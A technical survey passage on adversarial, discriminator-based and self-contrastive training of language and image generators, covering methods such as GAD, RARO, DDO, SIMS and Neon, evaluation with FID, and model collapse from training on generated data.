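4. Update the generator to make its high-scoring answers more likely and its low-scoring ones less likely.

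Goodfellow and colleagues introduced this game as the generative adversarial network (GAN). For images, the fourth step uses ordinary calculus. Pixel values vary smoothly with the generator's parameters, so the derivative of the score passes back through the pixels. This doesn't work for text because the generator draws each token at random from a fixed list. If training raises a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.2001, the same random draw will almost always pick the same token and leave the score unchanged.

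Reinforcement learning avoids the problem by differentiating the probability of the text instead of the text itself:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}D(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[D(y)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y)\big]$$

Here the score $D(y)$ only multiplies the gradient $\nabla\log p_\theta(y)$. Subtracting a constant from every score leaves the average update unchanged, because this gradient averages zero over the model's own answers. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the algorithm used in most recent work, samples a group of answers per prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each score and usually divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

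In the first three-answer example, the model gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the best classifier scored them 0.75, 0.5 and 0.17, so the model's average score is 0.38. Without the division, the update raises A's logit at a rate of 0.2 × (0.75 − 0.38), or about 0.07, raises B's at about 0.04, and lowers C's at about 0.11.

### Where the game comes to rest

If the discriminator in this example is frozen, the generator does best by always answering A, which raises its average score from 0.38 to 0.75. A discriminator retrained on the new answers would score A at only 0.6/1.6, or 0.375, because the generator now gives A more often than the demonstrators do. Matching the demonstrators would score 0.5. Training can therefore settle on the human distribution only if the discriminator keeps learning.

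An up-to-date discriminator also gives the generator a different gradient from SFT's. With SPIN's pairwise loss, the best score is the log density ratio plus a constant, as Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove for a separate discriminator. Using that score as the reward gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y)}{p_\theta(y)}\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y)\right]=-\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{data}})$$

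So the generator reduces the reverse KL divergence, while SFT reduces the forward one. This matters when the network can't represent $p_{\text{data}}$. At the best SFT model, SFT and SPIN both have an average gradient of zero, but the gradient of the reverse KL is generally not zero, so a discriminator can still change the model. SFT has already maximized the average log-probability of the human answers, so any further change lowers it, even though the model's samples could become harder to distinguish from human text.

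The generator also learns only from its own samples. If it has almost stopped giving answer B, it will rarely sample B and so rarely receive the high score that would make B more likely again. SFT and SPIN train directly on the demonstrators' answers, so they can restore B.

### The first GANs for text

Early text GANs were meant to fix exposure bias, the mismatch between training on human text and generating from the model's own output. *Neural Language Generation* (2020), a survey, describes the models as unstable and extremely sensitive to their random starting values, and concludes that adversarial training hurt performance. One approach avoided sampling by showing the discriminator the generator's full list of token probabilities. Real text in that format has a one for the actual token and zeros elsewhere, so a discriminator could tell real text from generated text without learning anything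 about language.

Caccia and colleagues (2018), in *Language GANs Falling Short*, showed that many reported gains came from measuring quality and ignoring variety. Changing the sampling temperature trades one for the other. For a model that gives three answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a temperature of one half makes the first more common and lowers the entropy from 1.03 to 0.85 nats. If the first answer is the best, quality improves without any training. They therefore compared models over a range of temperatures. Models trained by maximum likelihood beat the GANs over the whole range of trade-offs between quality and variety, and took less computation to train.

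*Training Language GANs from Scratch* (de Masson d'Autume et al., 2019) narrowed the gap with ScratchGAN, a model trained without likelihood pretraining. On news text, ScratchGAN did slightly better than maximum likelihood on a measure of the distance between the statistics of real and generated sentences. But maximum likelihood appeared to give more varied samples on a second test, which trains a new language model on the samples and checks how well it predicts real text. ScratchGAN's sentences were slightly more consistent across the whole sentence but less consistent from word to word.

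### Learning a reward from demonstrations

A related approach, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward that would explain the demonstrators' behaviour. In *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) choose a reward $r$ such that the model trained on it makes the demonstrators' answers as likely as possible. As with SPIN's opponent, that model's training objective includes a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$. With penalty weight $\beta$, the model's best distribution is $p_r\propto p_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$.

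Their Lemma 3.1 turns this nested problem into a game. The log-probability of an answer under $p_r$ is $r(y)/\beta+\log p_{\text{ref}}(y)-\log Z$, where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The term $-\log Z$ equals the smallest value of $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})-\mathbb{E}_p\,r/\beta$ over all models $p$. Substituting this gives

$$\max_r\min_p\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{r(y)-r(y')}{\beta}\right]+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})$$

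with $y$ from the demonstrators and $y'$ from $p$. The reward acts as the discriminator.

If $r$ can be any function, $p_r$ can be any distribution that the reference model covers, so the exact solution is the same as SFT's. In the paper's example, the solutions differ because the reward is capped at some value $R$. Suppose three answers start out equally likely and the demonstrators only ever give the third. SFT raises its probability to 100%, but training with a capped reward and $R/\beta=3$ raises it only to 91%.

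The first of the paper's two algorithms, reward-learning fine-tuning (RFT), alternates between training the reward and training the language model, but the experiment included only one alternation. The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter reward model on the whole dataset, froze it, and then trained a 1.4-billion-parameter language model on its scores. The experiment therefore doesn't test a game in which both sides keep learning. A third model rated the resulting language model higher than the SFT model, but the third model had also selected the 10,000 demonstrations.

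The second algorithm, implicit reward-learning fine-tuning (IRFT), needs no reward network because it uses the language model's log-probability ratio as the reward. Its average gradient equals SFT's when the samples are fresh, by Goodfellow's proof. In practice, IRFT uses SPIN's logistic loss. It includes SPIN as a special case but can sample new answers more often than SPIN does.

The paper's convergence theorem covers $T$ rounds of sampling with $K$ updates each. It bounds the smallest expected squared gradient during training by a multiple of $1/\sqrt{TK}+1/T$. With a single round of sampling, the bound does not approach zero, however long training lasts. With many rounds, it guarantees that training comes close to a stationary point, where the average gradient is zero. The model at that point need not match the human distribution, and according to the paper, "it is not clear what the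 policy converges to".

IRFT started from the same model as Chen and colleagues' SPIN experiments and raised its average score on six benchmarks from 59.47% to 61.03%. SPIN did almost as well with the same amount of training.

| Total training | Sampling once every two epochs (SPIN) | Five times every two epochs | Eight times every two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two epochs | 60.32 | 60.71 | 59.85 |
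| Four epochs | 61.02 | 61.03 | 60.25 |

If fresher samples were what SPIN lacked, the last column should have the highest scores, but it has the lowest.

### Distilling a chat model

Researchers have returned to the original game with large pretrained models. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trained small models to imitate GPT-5-Chat from about 200,000 of its answers, using a method called generative adversarial distillation (GAD). The discriminator is a copy of the small model with an added layer that outputs a score. Both networks first train on GPT-5-Chat's answers for one epoch. The game then runs for two more epochs, with the discriminator updated at every step.

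GPT-4o rated the answers against its own, and a score of 50 means equal quality. The table shows results for the largest student, Qwen2.5-14B, with average answer lengths in tokens.

| Test set | GPT-5-Chat score | SFT score | GAD score | GPT-5-Chat length | SFT length | GAD length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat | 51.7 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 329 | 319 | 439 |
| Dolly | 49.8 | 48.2 | 50.4 | 149 | 151 | 263 |
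| SelfInst | 49.7 | 49.4 | 51.1 | 189 | 200 | 284 |
| Vicuna | 49.9 | 49.7 | 51.6 | 379 | 403 | 500 |

GPT-4o rated GAD's answers higher than SFT's on all four sets, and human raters also preferred them in most comparisons. But GPT-4o also rated them higher than the answers of GPT-5-Chat, the model GAD was imitating, and they were between 32% and 77% longer. SFT came much closer to GPT-5-Chat's answer lengths and shared more of its short word sequences, so on these measures it matched GPT-5-Chat's distribution better. On LMSYS-Chat, GAD raised the average answer length from 322 tokens to 439, although Ye and colleagues say that it keeps the original model's lengths.

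While training a 7-billion-parameter student with GAD, Ma and colleagues measured how well the discriminator could tell the student's answers from GPT-5-Chat's. Before each update, they tested it on pairs with newly sampled student answers. Its accuracy averaged 89% over 748 updates, compared with the 50% expected if the two distributions were equal. The discriminator may have memorised some of GPT-5-Chat's answers from earlier epochs, so this figure could overstate the difference. Together with the lengths, though, it is strong evidence that the student had not converged.

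Part of the reason may be that the game leads the student to imitate only some of the demonstrator's answers. Ye and colleagues trained a toy student, limited to a single bell curve, to imitate a mixture of several. SFT spread the student's probability over all of them, while GAD concentrated it on the part the student could reach, as the reverse KL divergence predicts.

### Frozen, forgetful and overpowering discriminators

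Ye and colleagues also tested a frozen discriminator, trained for two epochs on answers from an SFT-trained student. After about 300 steps of training against it, the student wrote answers of up to 1,300 tokens, very unlike GPT-5-Chat's. The penalty for moving away from the starting model had a weight of 0.001, far too weak to prevent this. If we ignore GRPO's rescaling, training to convergence against a perfect frozen discriminator would be an exact SPIN round with λ = 0.001, which would multiply every difference in log gap by −999.

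They saw no such exploitation when they updated the discriminator at every step. However, they reported only checkpoints with answers of acceptable length, which would hide milder cases.

Updating the discriminator also creates problems, because one trained only on the latest answers can stop recognizing mistakes that the student no longer makes. Ma and colleagues replaced half of each discriminator batch with pairs from roughly the last 16 steps. The discriminator's accuracy fell below 50% once during a run, compared with six times under ordinary GAD. Average ratings rose by 1.0 to 2.0 points for both students and all three judge models, with three random seeds per method.

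Old samples can also make the generator overshoot, as reused samples do in SPIN, but the effect is small when the pool covers only 16 steps.

A discriminator can also be too good. When Ye and colleagues skipped the generator's epoch of SFT, the rating of the 7-billion-parameter student fell from 50.8 to 49.7, probably because the student's answers were too easy to identify. Skipping the discriminator's first epoch lowered the rating further, to 49.0. The 3-billion-parameter student did worse with a larger discriminator, scoring 47.8 with one of 7 billion parameters and 48.9 with one its own size.

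*Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) points to a problem in how GRPO uses GAD's scores. For about 8.5% of prompts, the scores for a group of answers barely differed, and this share stayed about the same throughout training. GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, which turns these small and possibly random differences into full-sized updates.

### Reasoning from final answers

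A discriminator is especially useful for models that reason in text before they answer. SPIN requires the probability of the final answer, which is impractical to compute because it is a sum over every line of reasoning that could lead to that answer. A discriminator can score the final answer alone, and reinforcement learning can use that score to train the reasoning.

In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) trained a single network both to answer questions and to identify which of two answers came from the demonstrator, with the option of declaring a tie. They compared this method, RARO, with three rounds of DPO that favoured the demonstrator's answers over new samples from the model, a procedure close to SPIN.

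| Task | SFT | DPO round 1 | DPO round 2 | DPO round 3 | RARO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic puzzles, 1.5B model (% correct) | 40.7 | 40.4 | 32.5 | 32.2 | 54.4 |
| Mathematics, 7B model (% correct) | 42.3 | 36.9 | 36.5 | 32.8 | 57.5 |
| Poetry, 7B model (rating out of 100) | 65.4 | 61.6 | 66.5 | 54.1 | 77.3 |

The single-model method got worse on both mathematical tasks, and RARO was well ahead throughout. On the puzzles, much of the difference came from reasoning. RARO solved only 33.1% of them with a limit of 256 tokens, less than SFT, and 61.3% with a limit of 4,096. At the standard limit of 2,048 tokens, it solved 54.4%, only slightly less than the 57.7% solved by reinforcement learning with an exact check of each answer.

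RARO keeps updating its critic, which compares answers, and draws half of the critic's training pairs from a store of all past answers. Without the store, the critic's reward began to swing widely after about 300 steps. Cai and colleagues believe the model was cycling through tricks that the critic had forgotten. The critic eventually labeled every pair a tie, which ended learning. It also labeled every pair a tie when it had to give its verdict without reasoning first.

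The reward for ties makes this outcome likely. In the mathematics runs, the critic received 1 for a correct choice and 0.55 for a tie, so a tie had the higher expected reward whenever the critic's chance of choosing correctly was below 55%. Even in a successful run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, about 70% of verdicts were ties. That model answered 41% of test questions correctly. If its accuracy in training was no higher, at least 29% of its answers were wrong but still received the model's 0.6 reward for a tie.

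Results from 2026 differ on how much a discriminator can learn beyond style. Damani, Puri and colleagues (*Right in the Right Way*, 2026) trained one on bug fixes written by people and updated it alongside the generator. When the discriminator's score was the only reward, the model learned to make small edits like a human programmer's, but the share of fixes that worked didn't improve. Multiplying that score by the result of the programs' tests raised accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept the edits small. The researchers warn that a discriminator reading raw text may rely on length or formatting, so for stories they gave it compressed descriptions instead.

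*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with a discriminator as the only reward. On four-digit multiplication, training with discriminators of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters matched training with an exact check. On a task that combines arithmetic and code, training with a 32-billion-parameter discriminator overtook training with the exact check after 4,000 steps. Each multiplication prompt has only one right answer, so resembling the demonstrators is the same as being correct, but a bug can have many fixes that look human and don't work.

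Larger discriminators helped Bou and colleagues, although they had hurt GAD. This may be because Bou and colleagues usually skip the discriminator's update when its recent accuracy is above a threshold, which keeps the discriminator from getting too far ahead of the generator.

### One network or two

Li and colleagues, who proved that SPIN converges for λ of at least 1, describe SPIN and adversarial imitation as the same game between a reward and a language model. But SPIN's reward has to be a multiple of the change in the model's own log-probability. A separate discriminator can read a whole answer before scoring it. It could learn, for example, that demonstrators who say they lack current data don't go on to give growth forecasts. The SPIN model did both for Horsham. However, SPIN never searches for text that a fixed scorer overrates, whereas the student trained against a frozen discriminator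 did.

For chat, a separate discriminator may not be worth the extra training time. In *SODA*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) sampled one answer per prompt from the original student, briefly trained the student with SFT, and then used DPO to favour GPT-5-Chat's answers over the samples. This matched or beat GAD's published ratings in 15 of 16 comparisons, by 0.9 points on average. Training took about 4 hours instead of 40.

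Sampling new answers partway through training made SODA worse. Qwen2.5-3B's rating fell from 49.2 to 48.5 with new samples at step 100, and to 47.8 with new samples at step 200. This seems to contradict *SPACE*, where new samples helped. One explanation is that a model can get higher ratings by overshooting GPT-5-Chat. SODA's negative examples come from the model before SFT, so even a student that already matched GPT-5-Chat would keep moving away from its old answers. On all four test sets, SODA's version of Llama-3.1-8B was rated 0.1 to 2.0 points above GPT-5-Chat.

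Ratings therefore can't show which approach comes closer to the demonstrators. The discriminator used in training can't either, because the generator has adapted to it. Bou and colleagues ran a more independent test on abstracts of grants from the US National Institutes of Health. They trained a model on real abstracts, then asked scientists and a panel of language models to tell its abstracts from real ones. Both groups were less able to do this than with abstracts from leading general-purpose models.

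## Image generators, where distance to the data is measured

Researchers who train image generators routinely measure how far generated images are from real ones. By this measure, self-contrastive training kept improving some image models for a dozen rounds or more, while SPIN's benchmark scores levelled off after two or three. But the measure misses some differences, and methods that use no real images in their second stage of training reach almost the same values.

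### Distance, fidelity and coverage

The usual measure is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). Inception, a network trained to recognise objects, turns each image into a list of numbers called features. FID compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the features of real images ($r$) with those of generated images ($g$), usually 50,000 of them:

$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

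If the features follow bell curves, this is the squared distance between the two curves, as *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) explains. Lower is better. With a single feature, the formula reduces to $(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2+(\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. If the real images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a model gets 0.25 if it has the right mean but half the standard deviation, or the right standard deviation but a mean that is off by 0.5. FID therefore rises both when a model loses variety and when its images become less realistic.

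Precision and recall measure these two faults separately. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) proposed them for generators, and *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019) simplified the calculation. The simplified method draws a sphere around each image's features, just large enough to reach its third-nearest neighbour in the same set. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside some real image's sphere, and recall is the share of real images that fall inside some generated image's sphere. Invented content lowers precision, and missed content lowers recall. But neither depends on how often the model produces each kind of image, so a model with the wrong proportions can score well on both.

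FID can be badly misleading because it compares only the means and covariances of image features. *What FID Hides* (2026) reports that 512 images of visual noise, adjusted until their features had nearly the right mean and covariance, got an FID of 24.7, better than the 58.6 of real images outside the reference set. FID can also be misleading for ordinary generators. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared two versions of a face generator with about the same FID. One produced good faces with limited variety, while nearly all of the other's faces were low quality.

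Small differences in FID mean little. Dufour (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, trained several hundred image models and found that FID varies by 1–2% between runs of the same recipe. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, showed that computing FID from a limited number of images biases it by an amount that depends on the model, so using the same number of images for every model doesn't make the comparison fair. A very low FID also doesn't prove convergence. According to *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026), the best generators now get a lower FID than real validation images, yet their images are still clearly distinguishable from real ones.

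### Direct Discriminative Optimization

Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Discriminative Optimization*, fine-tuned diffusion models and others against frozen copies of themselves. Their method, DDO, uses the ratio between the model's probability for an image and the frozen copy's as a discriminator:

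$$L=-\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta}{p_t}\Big)-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{p_t}\log\sigma\Big(-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta}{p_t}\Big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

With α and β both 1, this is *SPACE*'s loss with one generated example per real one, and an exact round reaches $p_{\text{data}}$. But the log-probability of an image can run into the thousands, which would make the loss level off almost immediately, so Zheng and colleagues set β between 0.01 and 0.1. They prove that, for a suitable α, the best model then follows SPIN's update rule with β in place of λ, so exact rounds at these settings would overshoot and diverge. They point out the overshoot and avoid training to the minimum of the loss in each round. Instead, they measure FID throughout the round and start the next one from the version with the lowest FID.

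| Images | Diffusion model | Rounds | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no class labels | EDM | 12 | 1.97 | 1.38 |
| CIFAR-10, with class labels | EDM | 16 | 1.85 | 1.30 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 pixels | EDM2-S | 24 | 1.60 | 0.97 |
| ImageNet, 512 × 512 pixels | EDM2-L | 28 | 1.96 | 1.26 |

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the first round of DDO produced almost half of the total gain, lowering FID to 1.72 without class labels and 1.58 with them. When Zheng and colleagues continued the original likelihood training instead, FID did not improve and sometimes got worse.

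The later rounds are harder to interpret. Each CIFAR-10 round consisted of about 20 runs with different values of α and β, and Zheng and colleagues measured FID about 30 times per run, so they chose the best of roughly 600 models in each round. After the first round, FID fell by an average of 2.0% per round without class labels and 1.3% with them. Dufour recommends treating differences below about 1.3% as inconclusive, so lucky choices could explain part of the later gains.

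They stopped when further rounds brought negligible improvement. They also lowered the learning rate and changed the mix of noise levels in the last rounds on ImageNet, so the plateau doesn't show that the models had matched the data distribution.

DDO also improved VAR, which generates an image as a sequence of discrete tokens, much as a language model generates text. Two rounds of 80 updates each lowered the smaller VAR model's FID from 11.33 to 3.12. Truncated sampling already brought the original model to 3.62 without extra training, so most of DDO's gain probably came from removing unlikely images. But DDO reached 3.12 with plain sampling, so by this measure the model's own distribution moved closer to the data.

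### SPIN on images

In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied SPIN to a diffusion model. The probability of a finished image is a sum over every sequence of denoising steps that could lead to it, which is impractical to compute, so their loss compares individual steps instead. They prove that $p_{\text{data}}$ is a fixed point, as it is in the original SPIN.

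Three rounds of training raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's average on four automatic ratings from 7.01 to 7.27, 7.40 and then 7.41, compared with 7.19 for SFT. These results resemble SPIN's early gains and plateau on text. We can learn equally little from them about distance to the target, because Yuan and colleagues used ratings instead of FID. The ratings are also weak evidence of quality, since one of them, a score for visual appeal, agreed with people's choice between two images only 52% of the time. The experiment also doesn't test convergence to real photographs, because the target images came from other generators.

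### Moving away from a self-trained copy

A model can also use its own images as a warning. Alemohammad, Humayun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data*, fine-tuned a copy of a diffusion model on the model's own images, which makes the copy worse, and then steered the original away from the copy. At each denoising step, a diffusion model computes a direction $s$ in which to change the image to make it more probable. Their method, SIMS, replaces the original model's direction with

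$$s=s_{\text{base}}+\omega\,(s_{\text{base}}-s_{\text{self}})$$

where $s_{\text{self}}$ is the fine-tuned copy's direction and ω sets the strength. At ω = 0, the result is the original model. As ω increases, FID falls to a minimum and then rises. On 512-pixel ImageNet images, the original model's FID was 2.56 and the fine-tuned copy's was 6.07. Steering away from that copy with ω = 0.7 gave 1.73, at the cost of running two networks for every image.

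They also repeated the process for 100 generations on a two-dimensional bell curve. Each new model trained on the same 1,000 real points plus some generated by the previous model. With 125 generated points and the best ω, the average distance from the true distribution settled at 0.996 times its first-generation value. With 1,000 generated points, it rose to 1.2 times that value, compared with 6.7 times under ordinary training. Extrapolation limited or prevented decline, but repeating it didn't bring the models steadily closer to the true distribution.

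Alemohammad, Wang and Baraniuk (2025), in *Neon*, apply the same idea to the network's parameters, so that generating an image requires only one network:

$$\theta_{\text{Neon}}=\theta_{\text{base}}+w\,(\theta_{\text{base}}-\theta_{\text{self}})$$

Let $k$ be the strength $w$ times the size of the fine-tuning step. For small steps, the loss on real data is approximately

$$R(k)\approx R(0)+ck+\tfrac12 zk^2$$

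where $z$ is the curvature of the loss along this direction. The slope $c$ is the inner product of two gradients, one of the loss on real data and one of the loss on generated data, and it is negative when they point in roughly opposite directions. The loss is then lowest at $k=-c/z$. At twice that distance the whole gain has gone, and beyond it the model is worse than the original. Experiments on CIFAR-10 showed this shape. As $w$ increased, precision fell steadily, while recall rose to a peak near the $w$ with the lowest FID and then fell. The gain in FID came from greater coverage, at some cost in fidelity.

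### The condition on the sampler

Goodfellow's proof implies that fine-tuning a model on unlimited samples drawn exactly from its own distribution would leave it unchanged on average. Neon's theory therefore relies on samplers that distort the distribution. Alemohammad and colleagues call a sampler mode-seeking if it favours images to which the model already assigns high probability, as low temperatures and truncation do. They prove that extrapolation helps if the base model is already close to the best one and fine-tuning on its samples would push it roughly in the direction of its remaining error. They argue that mode-seeking samplers meet the second condition near a good model. For diffusion models, the argument needs an extra assumption about how the denoising steps behave. They expect extrapolation to do harm with a sampler that favours unlikely images, such as one with a temperature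 above 1.

A small calculation made for this report shows that the effect of moving a model away from its own samples depends on the model's error as well as the sampler. Suppose three kinds of image have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the data, and the sampler uses a temperature of one half. A model that gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 is too peaked. Moving it away from its samples by a step of size one changes the probabilities to 0.531, 0.354 and 0.115, and the forward KL divergence falls from 0.047 to 0.031. A model that gives 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 is already too flat, and the same step flattens it further, so the divergence rises from 0.030 to 0.042.

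*When Should Self-Training Be Reversed?* (Goyal and Yadav, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion. For samplers of this kind, it shows that fine-tuning on samples lowers a measure of the model's entropy and extrapolation raises it. Extrapolation corrects the model only if raising the entropy also brings the model closer to the data. The paper distinguishes correcting the model from compensating for the sampler. For example, a model with probabilities of 0.415, 0.322 and 0.263 doesn't match the data, but sampling from it at a temperature of one half gives the data's probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. FID would be perfect because it measures only the samples.

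The VAR results suggest that guidance, a technique that raises fidelity but reduces variety, can compensate for the spread that Neon's extrapolation adds. Truncation improved the original model's FID so much that its distribution was probably already too spread out, and extrapolation would spread it further. Neon nevertheless lowered the smaller model's best FID from 3.30 to 2.01 when Alemohammad and colleagues tuned the extrapolation and guidance strengths together. When they tuned the two separately, FID fell only to 3.01.

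### Similar gains without real images

Some of the experiments with DDO, SIMS and Neon started from the same models, so their FIDs are roughly comparable.

| Images and model | Original | DDO | SIMS | Neon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no class labels, EDM | 1.97 | 1.38 | 1.41 | 1.38 |
| FFHQ faces, 64 × 64, EDM | 2.39 | – | 1.04 | 1.12 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64, EDM2-S | 1.58–1.60 | 0.97 | 0.92 | – |

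DDO trains on real images in every round, while SIMS and Neon fine-tune only on generated ones. The similar results suggest that much of DDO's gain may come from moving away from the frozen copy rather than from the comparison with real data. But real images still influenced SIMS and Neon through the extrapolation strength, which was chosen by FID.

The source of the images also matters. Neon lowered FID on CIFAR-10 from 1.97 to 1.59 with images from a different type of generator, so the useful direction is partly shared between generators. Artificially corrupted photographs brought no improvement.

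### What carries over to text

DDO and Neon both improved VAR, so discrete tokens are not an obstacle in themselves. Language models have an advantage, because they compute the exact log-probability of an answer in one pass, while diffusion models rely on an approximation averaged over noise levels. *SPACE* already uses DDO's unscaled loss on text. Two other papers use the loss for purposes that don't require the model to match human text. *Few-Step Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Self-Distillation* (2026) uses it to help language models generate text in fewer steps, and *Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization* (2025) adapts it for reinforcement learning.

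Neon's argument about temperature and truncation also applies to language models, but Alemohammad and colleagues tested only image generators. SFT heavily penalises missed content, so a language model too small to match its demonstrators may have too broad a distribution after SFT. Extrapolation would then move the model's full distribution further from the demonstrators', even if its truncated samples improved.

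Text datasets rarely contain many real samples for each prompt. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class and ImageNet has about 1,300, while the SPIN experiments had one demonstrator's answer per prompt. Researchers can pool answers to many prompts and compare their features, and *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* included a test on generated text. But a model that gave good answers to the wrong prompts could score perfectly on pooled measures. A closer equivalent to the image datasets would be a thousand demonstrators' answers to each of a few dozen prompts. Collecting them from people would be expensive, but it would be cheap when the demonstrator is another model, as it was for UltraChat.

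## Repeated training on model output and the loss of variety

SIMS and Neon rely on an image model getting worse when it trains on its own images. Repeating that training for many generations leads to model collapse, the progressive loss of rare content and accuracy. Self-contrastive fine-tuning also uses the model's own output in every round, but as negative examples alongside human answers, so the best-known proofs of collapse don't apply. The model can still lose variety in other ways, and the published SPIN experiments don't measure whether it does.

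### How a rare answer disappears for good

*RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates the basic mechanism with a die. Someone rolls a fair die ten times, happens not to roll a 2, and reweights the die to match the ten results. The new die can never land on 2, however often the process repeats. Any given number has a 16% chance of being lost in the first ten rolls.

A model that refits itself perfectly to a limited sample of its own answers behaves in the same way. On average, each answer's probability stays the same from one round to the next. But an answer whose probability reaches zero never returns, and over enough rounds only one answer remains. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) showed that the chance of a given answer being the one that remains equals its original probability.

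The chance that two independent answers differ is a simple measure of variety. With $M$ samples per round, this chance falls on average by a fraction $1/M$ each round. If three answers start with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, two draws differ 62% of the time. With ten samples per round, that figure falls to an average of 22% after ten rounds and 8% after twenty. With 50,000 samples per round, the size of SPIN's first round, halving the chance would take about 35,000 rounds.

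Rare answers disappear much sooner. The table shows the chance that an answer has disappeared permanently when each round refits the model to 50,000 samples. These figures come from a standard calculation for populations that reproduce at random.

| Original frequency of the answer | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500,000 | 90% | 97% | 98% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
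| 1 in 5,000 | 0.005% | 4% | 18% |
| 1 in 500 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

After ten rounds, overall variety would have fallen by only 0.02%, so an average over all answers would not reveal the loss. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that performance on rare items also deteriorates early in real models.

A bell curve also narrows when someone repeatedly refits its mean and variance to its own samples. With ten samples per round, the variance typically falls by about 11% each time and reaches a tenth of its original value after twenty rounds. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance tends to zero with probability one, while the expected squared distance from the original distribution grows without limit. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that the distance grows because the mean drifts, not because the variance vanishes.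 In almost every run, however, the variance shrinks so fast that the mean soon stops moving. Rare runs with enormous variance account for the growth in the average distance.

These proofs assume that each generation trains only on samples from the newest model. The published paper misprinted this assumption, and *Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025) fixes the error.

### Language models retrained on their own text

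Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. The model was then given each block of 64 tokens in the training data and generated the next 64, and these continuations became the training data for the next model. They ran each experiment five times.

Fine-tuning on real text lowered the models' perplexity on such text from 115 to 34. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a perplexity of 34 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens.

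In Shumailov and colleagues' experiments, later generations did worse when they trained only on generated text. The paper reports a degradation of "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which is hard to reconcile with the starting perplexity of 34. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the plot in an earlier version of the paper shows perplexity rising, falling part of the way back, and levelling off 12.5% to 50% above that of the first model. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation, performance declined only slightly. But they also trained these models for ten epochs instead of five, so the original data may not account for the whole difference.

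More of the later models' text had a high probability under the first model, which suggests a loss of variety. But the later models also wrote some text that the first model would almost never have produced. The ninth-generation model, given a passage about medieval church architecture, wrote about jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Penalising repetition didn't help, and it doubled the perplexity.

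The experiment doesn't isolate the mechanism in the proofs, because the models generated text with beam search instead of random sampling. They kept the five most probable partial continuations at each step and returned the best complete one. Like sampling at a very low temperature, this leaves out less likely continuations even when the model gives them the right probabilities, so variety would fall even with unlimited data.

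### Replacing old data or adding to it

In most real projects, developers keep their old data when they generate more. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared keeping old data with replacing it by training small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories. Each new model trained either on only the previous model's stories or on all the original and generated stories so far. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the demonstrators were other models, as in the SPIN experiments.

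The table shows the loss on original stories for a model with 9 million parameters. Lower is better.

| Training data for later models | Temperature | Model 1 | Model 4 | Model 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest model's stories only | 1.0 | 1.82 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| Newest model's stories only, in growing numbers | 1.0 | 1.82 | 2.18 | – |
| All stories so far | 1.0 | 1.82 | 1.74 | – |
| Newest model's stories only | 0.3 | 1.82 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
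| All stories so far | 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | – |

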